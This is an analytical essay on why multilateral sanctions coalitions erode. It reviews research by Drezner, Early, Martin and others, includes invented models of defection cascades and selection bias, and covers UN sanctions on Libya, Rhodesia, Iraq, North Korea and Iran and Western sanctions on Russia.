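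The finding about allies appeared in two earlier articles. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early 2009) found it in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990. *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (Early 2012) added that allies cooperate when they have little trade with the target to lose, but use the alliance as cover for trading with it when they have a lot to gain. Sponsors therefore find it easiest to recruit the allies whose help matters least. The Libyan sanctions fit this pattern, since the European governments that bought Libyan oil accepted a flight ban and the Council did not restrict oil sales.

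Closer military ties may partly offset the temptation to bust sanctions. According to *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, a summary of an article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, large and lasting deployments of American troops reduce the likelihood and volume of sanctions busting, but only where the host also has a formal defence pact with the United States. Without a pact, busting may be more common where troops are present. This is compatible with Early's result if a pact without troops mainly protects a state that busts sanctions, while a pact with troops also gives it something it would not want to lose.

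Early studied American sanctions, which most of the states that undercut them had never agreed to follow. The Security Council's resolutions on the Taliban, by contrast, bound Pakistan and the Emirates. Profit also explains concealed trade better than it explains open defiance, such as the presidents' flights to Tripoli.

### Why broad coalitions backslide

One state, the sponsor, usually wants the sanctions most, and the others would rather let it bear the cost. Lisa Martin argues in *Coercive cooperation* (1992) that the sponsor wins the others over with threats and promises, which work only if those governments believe them. The sponsor makes them credible by accepting heavy costs itself and by working through an international institution, because backing down would then embarrass it before a larger audience.

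Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied 99 cases since 1945 and found that costly measures went with high levels of cooperation. She also found contagion, meaning that each state that joins makes the next more likely to join. However, her predictions of how many states will join are very imprecise, with margins of error that reach down to a single state. The data also include only sanctions that some government imposed, so they leave out cases where every government waited for another to lead.

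In one of her two case studies from 1982, the United States threatened its European allies to get them to join its embargo on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. But American firms were lobbying to soften the measures, and members of Congress had introduced bills to end them, so the allies had good reason to doubt that Congress would support a trade war.

Britain did better when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, the ten members of the European Community agreed on 10 April to ban Argentine imports. Italy and Ireland did not join the next decision, on 17 May, and a week later Denmark replaced the Community's rules with equivalent national ones. The other members did not follow Italy and Ireland. Britain dealt with these governments on many other matters every week, which gave them more to lose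 by leaving than they would have had in a coalition formed only for the Falklands.

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, began with an awkward result. Governments spend heavily on winning partners for sanctions, yet no statistical test had found that more cooperation brought more success, and at least four studies had found the reverse. Drezner considered three explanations, using cases from 1914 to 1990:

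- Sponsors seek partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where the target would resist anyway.
- Sponsors win partners by appealing to a principle, and then cannot compromise on it.
- Sponsors form a coalition but cannot hold it together.

He found that cooperation was no greater in territorial disputes or between enemies, and that sanctions that appealed to sovereignty did not last longer.

The evidence for the third was much stronger. Drezner scored cooperation from 1 (none) to 4 (significant). Without the backing of an international organisation, each additional point of cooperation lowered the predicted concession by 0.59 points on the statistical model's underlying scale. With backing, each additional point raised it by 0.32. The backing itself lowered it by 1.40, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the same economic damage to the target, the totals are −2.38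 for a broad coalition without backing, −0.59 for a state acting alone and −0.11 for a broad coalition with backing.

Drezner concludes that institutional backing makes multilateral sanctions significantly more effective than unilateral ones. These totals suggest that its main benefit is to keep a broad coalition from being a liability. A backed coalition has only a small direct advantage over a country acting alone, but broad coalitions also do more economic damage, which further raises the predicted concession. Only 24 of the episodes had institutional backing, so these figures are imprecise.

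Drezner also distinguished smuggling by private traders from backsliding, in which a government reverses its policy, and concluded that backsliding was the main problem. Targets of large coalitions without an organisation's support lost about 3.3 percent of national income, against 3.7 percent where an organisation supported the sanctions. If smuggling had been the main problem, the targets of those unsupported coalitions should have lost little.

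His main example is the American grain embargo on the Soviet Union, which President Carter announced in January 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina withdrew, and in April it signed a five-year export agreement. Australia and then Canada increased their own sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

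Argentina had been the most reluctant of the exporting countries, and had promised restraint largely because it believed the others would show it too. When it left, the others lost that reason to hold back. Drezner argues that international organisations prevent this mainly by reassuring members that the others are staying, giving governments an excuse to resist their own exporters, and arranging payments to states that waver. They seldom punish a state that has left. A coalition always has reason to threaten punishment before a member leaves, but carrying out the threat afterwards harms the remaining members and may gain them little.

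### Why the studies disagree

Later work reversed the result Drezner had set out to explain. In *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used the newer Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset and found that sanctions by several states worked more often than sanctions by one. They also found support for the idea that which works better depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an institution is involved. When a coalition has several demands, the target can satisfy the members who care most about one of them and leave the rest to argue among themselves.

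In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested which results hold when the method changes. They took 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success and ran a separate analysis for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Two factors reliably helped both threatened and imposed sanctions succeed: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target. Among the earlier studies they survey, two found that cooperation among sponsors helped, one found no effect, and one, by Drezner, found that it hurt.

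Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Drezner's data end in 1990 and include only sanctions that governments imposed. TIES covers 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that never led to sanctions. Some targets give in when threatened because they expect a strong coalition. The researchers also defined success differently. Drezner asked how far the target met the sponsor's public demand, while Bapat and colleagues also counted any negotiated settlement. The Libyan settlement of April 1999 would be a plain success on their definition and probably a partial one on his.

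Drezner and Early seem to contradict each other about trade that gets past sanctions because they studied different states. Drezner looked mainly at coalition members, and his cost figures leave out assistance from third countries. Early looked at countries outside the American effort that increased their trade with the target. A coalition could keep all its members and still fail because its target found one good trading partner elsewhere.

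Early also doubts that a large institution can keep its members from busting sanctions. He and Robert Spice examined 164 sanctions episodes from 1950 to 2002, as he recounts in *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014). When the European Union or the Arab League imposed sanctions, their members were much less likely to bust them. Sanctions by the UN, the OAU and the Organization of American States had no such effect. Early and Spice attribute the difference to size, since a smaller organisation can watch its members more easily and tends to agree more on the need for sanctions.

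The UN result is hard to reconcile with the finding of Bapat and colleagues that institutions help, unless they help in some other way. For example, they may raise the target's costs by bringing in its main trading partners, even if a few profitable routes stay open. The Libyan case also complicates the argument about size. In 1997 the Arab League, one of the two organisations that had restrained their members, permitted its members to ignore parts of the UN's flight ban. A small organisation that is good at enforcing its own sanctions may be just as good at coordinating resistance to sanctions imposed by others.

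### Twenty states and a shrinking penalty

In an invented example of backsliding, twenty states apply the same sanctions. The burden of complying is 0.4 for the least burdened state, 0.8 for the next, and so on up to 8.0 for the twentieth. A state that leaves openly faces a penalty in lost reputation and diplomatic trouble equal to R(1 − d/20), where R is the full penalty and d is the number of states that have already left. The first state to leave faces the full penalty, but after ten have left, the next faces half. A state leaves when its burden exceeds the penalty.

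If R, the initial penalty for leaving, is 8.2, nobody leaves, because even the state that loses most by complying would lose more by leaving. If R is 7.5, that state leaves. Its departure reduces the penalty to 7.125, which is less than the 7.6 the next state loses by complying, so that state leaves too. Each departure lowers the penalty below the next state's loss from complying, until all twenty have left.

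| States already gone | Cost to the next state | Penalty, R = 7.5 | Penalty, R = 7.5, plus a fixed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.125 | 7.425 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 4.875 | 5.175 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 19 | 0.4 | 0.375 | Never reached |

The last column adds a penalty of 0.3 that stays the same however many states have left. Eight states still leave. The ninth would lose 4.8 whether it left or stayed, so it stays, and so do the eleven with lower costs. Whether the penalty shrinks as states leave matters more here than its initial size. Raising R from 7.5 to 7.8 would give the first state the same penalty as adding the fixed 0.3, but it would not stop any state from leaving, because the whole penalty would shrink as others left.

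If R, the reputational harm a government expects from defying sanctions, drops by less than 9 percent, from 8.2 to 7.5, full compliance can turn into none. In these terms, Libya's legal arguments lowered R because they let governments cite due process as a reason for defiance.

Even with a penalty of 8.2, the coalition is less secure than it looks. Suppose a state with a cost of 4.0 leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government. The penalty falls to 7.79, so the state with a cost of 8.0 leaves, and all the others with costs above 4.0 follow. Eleven states leave in total. If the state with a cost of 8.0 had left first instead, nobody would have followed, because the penalty would still have exceeded the next-highest cost. An unexpected defection may therefore be more dangerous to sponsors than an expected one.

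The example exaggerates how suddenly coalitions collapse. Its costs rise and its penalty falls in even steps, so the outcome depends only on whether R is above or below 8. With less regular costs, a coalition would often lose some members and then stabilize. The model also treats every state as equally important, though losing Argentina mattered more to the grain embargo than losing a country with no grain would have. It gives each state the same penalty, even though a government that depends on the sponsor for aid has more to lose.

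The model also leaves out time. Costs usually build up over the years, and a state that has left may come back. The model doesn't allow for partial defiance either, such as that of the African governments that sent a president to Tripoli but kept to most of the other sanctions. States in the model decide one at a time, whereas the OAU announced its decision for a whole bloc, so no single member had to be the first to face the consequences. The sponsors in the model take no action, but in 1998 the United States and Britain made Libya an offer before most of the flights had taken place.

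### Why evasion pays more when others comply

Evasion becomes more profitable as more governments enforce sanctions, because the target has fewer sellers to choose from and must pay more to those that remain. Drezner argues that these extra profits, which economists call rents, grow with the size of the coalition. Monitoring also becomes harder as more states join, so the chance of getting caught may fall. Open defiance follows the opposite pattern, since a government risks less by defying sanctions when many others already do.

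Each new smuggler, on the other hand, takes business from the rest, so evasion tends to concentrate on a few good routes rather than spread widely. Early expects the target to reinforce this, because dealing with a few well-placed partners is cheaper than finding new ones around the world. The Taliban's reliance on Pakistan and the Emirates fits this pattern. If a sponsor closes one route, prices rise and another becomes worth opening, so the sponsor may have to keep paying for enforcement just to hold the traffic steady.

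Sanctions can be widely evaded even when coalition members do not quarrel in public. In the early 1990s, every UN member was obliged to apply the trade sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro. Drezner cites a report that more than a thousand loaded lorries passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Albania disliked the Serbian government, but it could not stop the traffic on its own border either.

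The sponsor's own firms may also help undermine the sanctions. *Sanctions Enforcement* describes a study by Barry and Kleinberg, who argue that firms in sanctioning states move investment to third countries that are busting the sanctions or soon will be. The firms can then keep some of the trade without dealing with the target directly. Early saw something similar in Dubai in 2005, where traditional wooden cargo boats bound for Iran were stacked with American products.

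Evasion can also turn into open defiance. Smuggling enriches people outside the government's control, and Drezner argues that a government unable to stop it comes under pressure to legalise and tax the trade. A government can act more discreetly by staying in the coalition and enforcing less. Mansfield (1995), in *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions*, notes that members of COCOM, the Western group that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, could relax their controls without leaving it. Such a government avoids the penalty for defiance and lets its firms share the profits of evasion.

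### Compensation and public naming

Compensation reduces the cost of complying. In the invented example with R at 7.5, the sponsors could stop the collapse by paying 0.5 to the state with the highest cost and 0.1 to the next. Those two would then have no reason to leave, so the penalty would not fall for the other eighteen and the entire coalition would hold. Under a fixed penalty of 0.3, eight members would still leave. In practice, the sponsors would not know each state's true cost. Every government would have a motive to exaggerate its own, and those that received nothing would ask why they had been left out.

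After the Security Council imposed its embargo on Iraq in 1990, twenty-one states applied for help under Article 50 of the UN Charter. Since the article provides no money, the help they received came mainly from individual governments and lending institutions. Drezner mentions payments to Jordan, Turkey and other states near Iraq, and large debts that the United States forgave to win support.

Compensation worked best where a state's losses were easy to identify, such as lost trade with a neighbour. It would have done less to stop the flights to Tripoli, which African governments justified on principle and for which Libya was reportedly paying them. Compensation can also lead to a bidding war. To keep Argentina in the grain embargo, the United States would have had to match the Soviet offer, and the other exporters could then have demanded as much.

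Public naming makes evasion politically riskier by exposing it. The best-known attempt concerned UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement that paid for its war with diamonds. In March 2000 a UN panel accused two serving presidents, Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, of helping UNITA evade sanctions. Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who had criticised the OAU's decision on Libya, chaired the committee that received the report. The next month the Security Council said it would consider measures against states that broke the sanctions, but it never imposed any on Togo or Burkina Faso for helping UNITA.

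Compaoré's two breaches show that naming a violator is useful when he denies the breach. He denied helping UNITA, so an accusation backed by evidence could hurt him. But he had flown to Tripoli openly in 1998, and an official list of visitors would only have given Libya more of the publicity it wanted.

Naming violators can also make other governments less willing to comply. Members stay partly because they believe the others are staying, and a long list of violators weakens that belief. In the invented example, this would be like announcing a higher d than anyone had suspected. Naming is probably safest when there are only a few evaders, the coalition is otherwise holding, and some consequence is ready if the evaders continue.

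### Secondary sanctions and re-exports to Russia

Secondary sanctions come closest to the fixed penalty in the example. The United States can deny a foreign bank access to dollars whatever other governments think of the bank's conduct, so the threat does not automatically weaken as more states leave the coalition. The penalty is not completely fixed, though, because punishing one small bank does the United States little harm, but cutting off the main banks of several large economies would damage American trade and finance.

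Secondary sanctions can drive away partners the sponsor needs for other purposes, as the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act did with European governments. By Drezner's account, the act helped keep foreign capital out of Iran, but Iran did not change its foreign policy.

The sanctions on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are a larger test. Russia's veto ruled out Security Council sanctions, so the coalition consists of governments that chose to join, chiefly the United States, the members of the European Union, Britain and Japan. Turkey, the Emirates, China and the Central Asian states did not join. European exports to Kyrgyzstan and Armenia multiplied in 2022, well beyond what two small economies could plausibly absorb, and much of the increase went on to Russia. The argument about rents predicts this, because Western firms had left the Russian market and anyone who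 could still supply it earned more.

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order under which foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry could lose their accounts with American banks or have their assets in the United States frozen. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China soon began to delay or refuse Russian payments, including some for ordinary goods. Turkish exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. Chinese exports to Russia fell by about 16 percent in March, the first year-on-year drop since mid-2022.

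The threat worked fast because the firms it targeted had far more to lose than their Russian business was worth. A large Turkish or Chinese bank needs dollars every day, and it could comply without its government joining the sanctions. Early's point that private firms do most of the sanctions-busting helps to explain why penalizing a firm can succeed where diplomacy with its government has failed.

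The effect on total trade did not last. China's exports to Russia for 2024 as a whole reached a record, about 4 percent above 2023. Payments had moved to small regional banks with little dollar business, and to intermediaries who charged for the risk. The United States responded by sanctioning Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025, and in July the European Union listed two small Chinese banks in towns on the Russian border. But a bank that specialises in such payments has already accepted most of the harm a sponsor can do to it, so the threat that moved the large banks deters it much less.

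Chinese exports to Russia then fell by about a tenth in 2025. Car sales account for much of the decline, and Russia had raised its own fees on imported vehicles while high interest rates held back buyers, so the bank penalties shouldn't get most of the credit. Total trade is also a poor measure of whether the penalties worked, because they were meant to keep electronics and machine tools from arms factories, and a small flow of those goods can matter more than a large flow of cars. The higher fees on payments cost Russia real money, but a government at war could afford them for the parts it needed most.

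In February 2026 the European Commission proposed banning European exports of certain machine tools and radios to countries where the risk of re-export to Russia was high. Such a ban does not depend on those countries' willingness to enforce sanctions, but it also cuts off honest buyers there and gives their governments a new grievance against the coalition.

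## How long sanctions coalitions have held

The coalition against Russia has lasted since February 2022, and observers can call it intact or failing depending on what they count as its end. Few coalitions end on a single day. Governments let some breaches pass, may later claim a right to commit them, and often go on applying part of the sanctions after that. Three lengths of time need separating:

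- the time to the first tolerated breach, meaning one that the sponsors know about and leave unpunished
- the time to declared defiance, when a group of states announces that it will stop complying
- the time to the loss of practical effect, when the target can get what the sanctions were meant to deny it at little extra cost

The flight ban on Libya took effect on 15 April 1992. About three years later, in April 1995, a Libyan aircraft carried pilgrims to Jeddah without permission, and nobody was penalised. Five years and five months after the ban began, the Arab League allowed its members to ignore part of it. The OAU issued its wider ultimatum after six years and two months, and the Council suspended the sanctions ten days before their seventh anniversary.

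Libya never reached the third point, because the controls on oil equipment were still hurting it while the flight ban was openly failing. The sanctions kept some practical effect for more than six years and might have kept it longer. Statisticians call such a case censored, because something else ended it before the event they wanted to time.

The sanctions on the Taliban had been in force for just under 22 months when al-Qaida attacked the United States, and the main routes through Pakistan stayed open throughout. No bloc ever declared that it would defy the sanctions. The first reported breaches of the arms embargo came about three months after it began. Most of the traffic carrying the Taliban's supplies was lawful and never stopped, so it makes little sense to ask when the sanctions lost their effect on those supplies.

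How long sanctions stay legally in force is a poor guide to how long the coalition behind them holds. In January 2002 the UN Security Council ended the flight ban on Afghanistan and redirected its other sanctions at named people and groups. It was still renewing them in December 2023, more than two years after the Taliban retook Kabul.

### Four other targets

None of the other targets in the table was a harbouring state. The sponsors wanted Rhodesia to accept majority rule, and Iraq, North Korea and Iran to give up weapons or nuclear work. These cases are better evidence of how coalitions behave than of what it takes to make a government hand someone over.

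| Target and dates of UN sanctions | First tolerated breach | Declared defiance | How the coalition eroded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, April 1992 to April 1999 | About 3 years | 5 years 5 months (Arab League, in part); 6 years 2 months (OAU) | Open breaches of the flight ban |
| Taliban, November 1999 to late 2001 | About 3 months into the arms embargo | None | Evasion and non-enforcement, alongside lawful trade |
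| Rhodesia, December 1966 to December 1979 | At once | At once (South Africa and Portugal); 5 years (United States) | Neighbours' refusal, concealed oil sales |
| Iraq, August 1990 to May 2003 | 9 months | 10 years (flights to Baghdad) | Tolerated border trade, smuggled oil, then open flights |
| North Korea, October 2006 to the present | Hard to date | None by late 2026 | Concealed trade and labour, loss of UN monitoring in 2024 |
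| Iran, December 2006 to January 2016 | Hard to date | None | Evasion, until an agreement ended the sanctions |
| Iran again, September 2025 to the present | About 4 months, by the American account | Before the sanctions returned (Russia and China) | Refusal to recognise that they exist |

### Rhodesia: a coalition that recovered

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. The Security Council asked states to cut trade voluntarily, then imposed its first mandatory sanctions in December 1966 and made them almost total in May 1968.

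South Africa never applied the sanctions on Rhodesia, and neither did Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique. British warships turned oil tankers away from the Mozambican port of Beira, but oil reached Rhodesia by other routes. Although Britain was the main sponsor of the sanctions, a British inquiry reported in 1978 that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped to supply the oil and that people in the British government had known. The United States had voted for the sanctions, but in 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which let American firms import Rhodesian chrome openly from January 1972.

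On all three measures this coalition had failed within about five years, but it then grew stronger. Mozambique became independent in 1975 and closed its border with Rhodesia in March 1976. Congress repealed the Byrd Amendment a year later. South Africa, by then Rhodesia's only major outlet, used that position in 1976 to press Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, into accepting majority rule in principle. A guerrilla war probably did more than the sanctions to bring about the settlement of December 1979. Still, compliance rose in the tenth year because a neighbouring government had changed, which counts against any theory of sanctions fatigue in which compliance only falls.

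### Iraq: leaks around a controlled account

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Jordan, which depended on Iraqi oil, soon told the sanctions committee about its imports. In May 1991 the committee "took note" of them, neither granting an exemption nor objecting. Turkey's trade in Iraqi diesel later grew under the same ambiguous status. The sanctions' sponsors tolerated both trades because they needed the Jordanian and Turkish governments for other purposes.

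States began openly defying the sanctions on Iraq after ten years. Iraq reopened Baghdad's international airport in August 2000, and in September a French aircraft landed there even though the sanctions committee had asked for a delay. Russian and Jordanian flights arrived the same month, and other Arab governments followed. France and Russia argued that the resolutions restricted cargo, so a passenger flight needed only a notification. Britain and the United States read the resolutions as requiring approval. The dispute resembled the one over flights to Tripoli two years earlier, except that two permanent members of the Security Council now supported the flights.

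The flights carried little. A pipeline through Syria, which began pumping Iraqi oil outside UN control late that year, was a much bigger leak. American investigators later put Iraq's illicit income from 1990 to 2003 at nearly $11 billion. But from the end of 1996 Iraq also sold about $64 billion of oil lawfully, under a programme that paid the proceeds into a UN-controlled account. The government therefore did not control most of Iraq's income, even while the embargo leaked.

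After the 2003 invasion, the same investigators found that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear programme and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Sanctions did not achieve this alone, since Iraq had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991, and inspections and bombing also contributed. Still, the coalition had continued to contain Iraq even while its members were openly flying to Baghdad. The sponsors had also repaired some of the damage to the coalition by asking for less. In May 2002 the Council agreed unanimously to let civilian goods through unless they appeared on a list for review.

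### North Korea: sanctions without the UN's monitors

The sanctions on North Korea have been in force since October 2006, longer than those on Rhodesia or Iraq. The UN Security Council voted for them unanimously after the country's first nuclear test, and in 2017 it added bans on exporting coal and on employing North Koreans abroad. A panel of experts reported on breaches from 2009. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April.

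Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024, according to their *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), as reproduced on the website Mr. Sanctions. The team's September 2026 report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, covers North Korean workers whom every state should have sent home by the end of 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

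Most of the workers are in China, which the team thinks hosts 20,000 to 70,000. China sent 10,000 to 20,000 home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 more arrived in the year to January 2026. Russia hosts another 15,000 to 30,000, some of whom build military drones. The team accuses the Russian government of disguising workers by giving them student visas. If so, Russia is evading the sanctions rather than defying them, since a government that claimed the sanctions didn't bind it would not need to pass off workers as students.

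These ranges are wide partly because the panel no longer exists. The team relies on its members' information and on open sources, and all eleven members are American allies or close partners, so China and Russia can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN body that included their nationals. But the team does not need their consent to publish. Before publishing, it wrote to 35 countries to give them a chance to reply, which is about as much as a body without a UN mandate can do.

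The veto's effect on North Korea's coal trade is hard to measure. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports on a study by a Seoul human rights group and the British research group Data Desk, which counted 783 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. Sanctioned ships made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019. The human rights group says the coal trade has accelerated since the veto.

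But the count includes every large cargo ship, whatever it carried, and the comparison starts five years before the panel closed. North Korea and Russia also became military partners in those years, which would have brought more ships with or without a panel. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tonnes of coal in 2025. The human rights group calls this a bare minimum, because it amounts to fewer than 40 shiploads. China alone imported about 22 million tonnes in 2016, the last full year before the ban. The intelligence service's estimate is about 7 percent of that, and even if the true figure were three times higher, the ban would still be costing North Korea most of its coal income.

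The Council still administers the sanctions in a small way. On 13 November 2026 its North Korea committee amended an entry on its sanctions list, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier the eleven governments and the European Union had restated their commitment to monitoring the sanctions and welcomed new American, Australian and EU measures. North Korea replied that sanctions would "never work" on it. They have not coerced it into giving up its nuclear weapons, and it has built more of them.

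### Iran: the same sanctions, twice

The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, and they lasted nine years. Russia and China had voted for them, and no group of states ever announced that it would disobey. The sanctions ended because Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of breaking that agreement and invoked its snapback provision, which automatically restores the old sanctions. The sanctions returned on 27 September, and the UN Secretariat put the committee's website and sanctions list back online, according to *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the UN's summary of a June 2026 Council meeting. Russia and China said the sanctions had not returned. Before that date, a Russian diplomat had told the Council that "there has been no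 snapback and there will be no ..." (RFE/RL, 2025).

They argue that the three European governments had no standing to trigger the provision, in part because these governments had kept some national sanctions on Iran and had not exhausted the agreement's dispute procedure. They also argue that the resolution endorsing the agreement expired on 18 October 2025, which removed Iran's nuclear programme from the Council's agenda. The Europeans and most other members reply that the trigger was valid, so only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work.

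In 1998, the African governments accepted that the Council had sanctioned Libya but argued that it had done so improperly. Russia and China deny that there is any decision to obey. This makes their position easier to defend at home. It also makes it harder to bargain over, because if they conceded anything about how to apply the sanctions, they would be admitting that the sanctions exist.

During the following year the two governments used the Council's own procedures to keep the sanctions from working:

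- They blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 because it included a briefing by the Iran committee.
- They opposed an American request in April to update the sanctions list.
- They rejected the candidates whom the Secretariat proposed for the panel of experts.

Disagreement over the committee also kept the Council from allocating the chairs of its subsidiary bodies. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran for a year. The vote was 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had by then formally existed for a year without any members, because the Council must appoint experts by consensus.

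The American delegate said the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The United States had already accused Russia of supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026 in breach of the restored arms ban, and VOA, the American government's broadcaster, repeated the accusation in an editorial. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China's delegate, speaking to the General Assembly on 1 October, blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and on two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations.

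The sponsors are now working around the Council. After the veto, the American delegation said it would stop trying to establish the panel and concentrate on getting a committee chair and an updated list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. By 1 October it was also seeking a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions, Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. The obvious model for this body is the team for North Korea.

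Nobody can yet say how much the restored UN sanctions have hurt Iran, because they are a small part of the pressure on it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and the United States also blockaded its ports and imposed further sanctions of its own. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* expected Iran to survive even the American sanctions unless the United States also took serious measures against China.

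### What the datasets can say about duration

Seven coalitions are too few for a useful average, but researchers have compiled much larger collections of sanctions cases. The best known, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), analysed 174 cases beginning with the First World War and judged about a third at least partly successful. In the 1990 edition, successful sanctions had lasted about three years on average and failures about eight. Early's data on American sanctions show a similar pattern, with failures lasting nearly nine years.

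Robert Pape, a critic of the collection, re-examined its cases and accepted only about 5 percent as successes. Reclassifying a case also moves its duration between the averages for successes and failures, so the three-year figure depends on the collection's generous definition of success.

These figures measure how long sanctions lasted, but a coalition can fall apart long before its sanctions end. Hufbauer and his colleagues give each case a single score for international cooperation, which doesn't show whether a coalition shrank over time, as the one against Iraq did. The Threat and Imposition data, whose later release covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, record when sanctions began and ended, but not when each participant stopped applying them. Either collection would count the Rhodesian sanctions as lasting 13 years, although two of Rhodesia's neighbours never joined and the main sponsor's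 own companies sold Rhodesia oil.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, comes closest to tracking change over time. It divided 23 UN sanctions regimes from 1991 to 2013 into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their purpose changed substantially. It found from these episodes that UN sanctions constrain their targets more often than they coerce them. But an episode may end because the Council tightened the sanctions, so a short episode may reflect a strong coalition. Each regime has nearly three episodes on average, so the average length of an episode would badly understate how long coalitions hold.

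A coalition's breadth is just as hard to measure from the data. Legally, every Security Council coalition includes all UN members, so counting members cannot distinguish the first Iranian coalition from the second. The two differ in whether the states that matter most to the target accept the sanctions, and none of the three collections was designed to record when that changes.

### Why long cases look worse than they are

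Targets that find it easy to give in do so early. The sanctions still running after ten years are therefore mostly those against governments that were never likely to yield, so their poor record is weak evidence of how time affects a coalition.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A hundred targets come under sanctions together. Fifty are easy, each with a 50 percent chance of yielding in any year, and fifty are hard, each with a 5 percent chance. The coalitions never weaken, and no target becomes more stubborn.

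| Years elapsed | Easy targets left | Hard targets left | Share of those left that yield in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 47.5 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 42.9 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 38.7 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 29.9 | 5.1% |

The yearly success rate falls by four-fifths. Anyone who saw only the last column would mistake this for coalitions weakening. If the sponsors give up on every target left after ten years, the successes will have lasted 2.9 years on average and the failures ten, close to the gap that Hufbauer and his colleagues found. Real coalitions do weaken, but a gap of that size would appear even if they didn't.

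Other selection effects bias the record in different directions. Lists of imposed sanctions leave out governments that gave in to a threat, so the recorded cases look even harder. Sponsors also choose what to ban with their partners in mind. The coalition against Libya held for six years partly because its members never had to give up Libyan oil, and a broader embargo might have collapsed in the first winter. A coalition can therefore last a long time because its sanctions require little sacrifice from the states applying them.

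A government that has already refused to hand someone over, knowing that sanctions would follow, isn't one of the fifty easy cases, so the hard cases are still the right comparison for it. The relevant figure is nearer the bottom of the table than the top, and sponsors should plan for a decade rather than three years.

### What happens when the Council cannot agree

Lifespan also depends on a drafting choice that the sponsors make at the beginning: what happens to the sanctions if the Council later deadlocks.

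| Rule | Result of a deadlock | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended sanctions | They continue | Libya, Iraq, North Korea |
| Sanctions with a fixed term | They lapse | Mali, 2023 |
| Open-ended sanctions, monitors with a fixed term | They continue unmonitored | North Korea, 2024; Iran, 2026 |
| Suspended sanctions with automatic restoration | They return | Iran, 2025 |

When sanctions last until the Council votes to end them, a single permanent member can keep them in place after most other members have turned against them, which lawyers call the reverse veto. The Council reviewed the Libyan measures 17 times by the end of 1997, and at each of that year's three reviews it found that the conditions for changing them did not exist, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 748 (1992)* (1997). These reviews gave dissatisfied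 third states no lawful way out, so those states were more likely to breach the sanctions.

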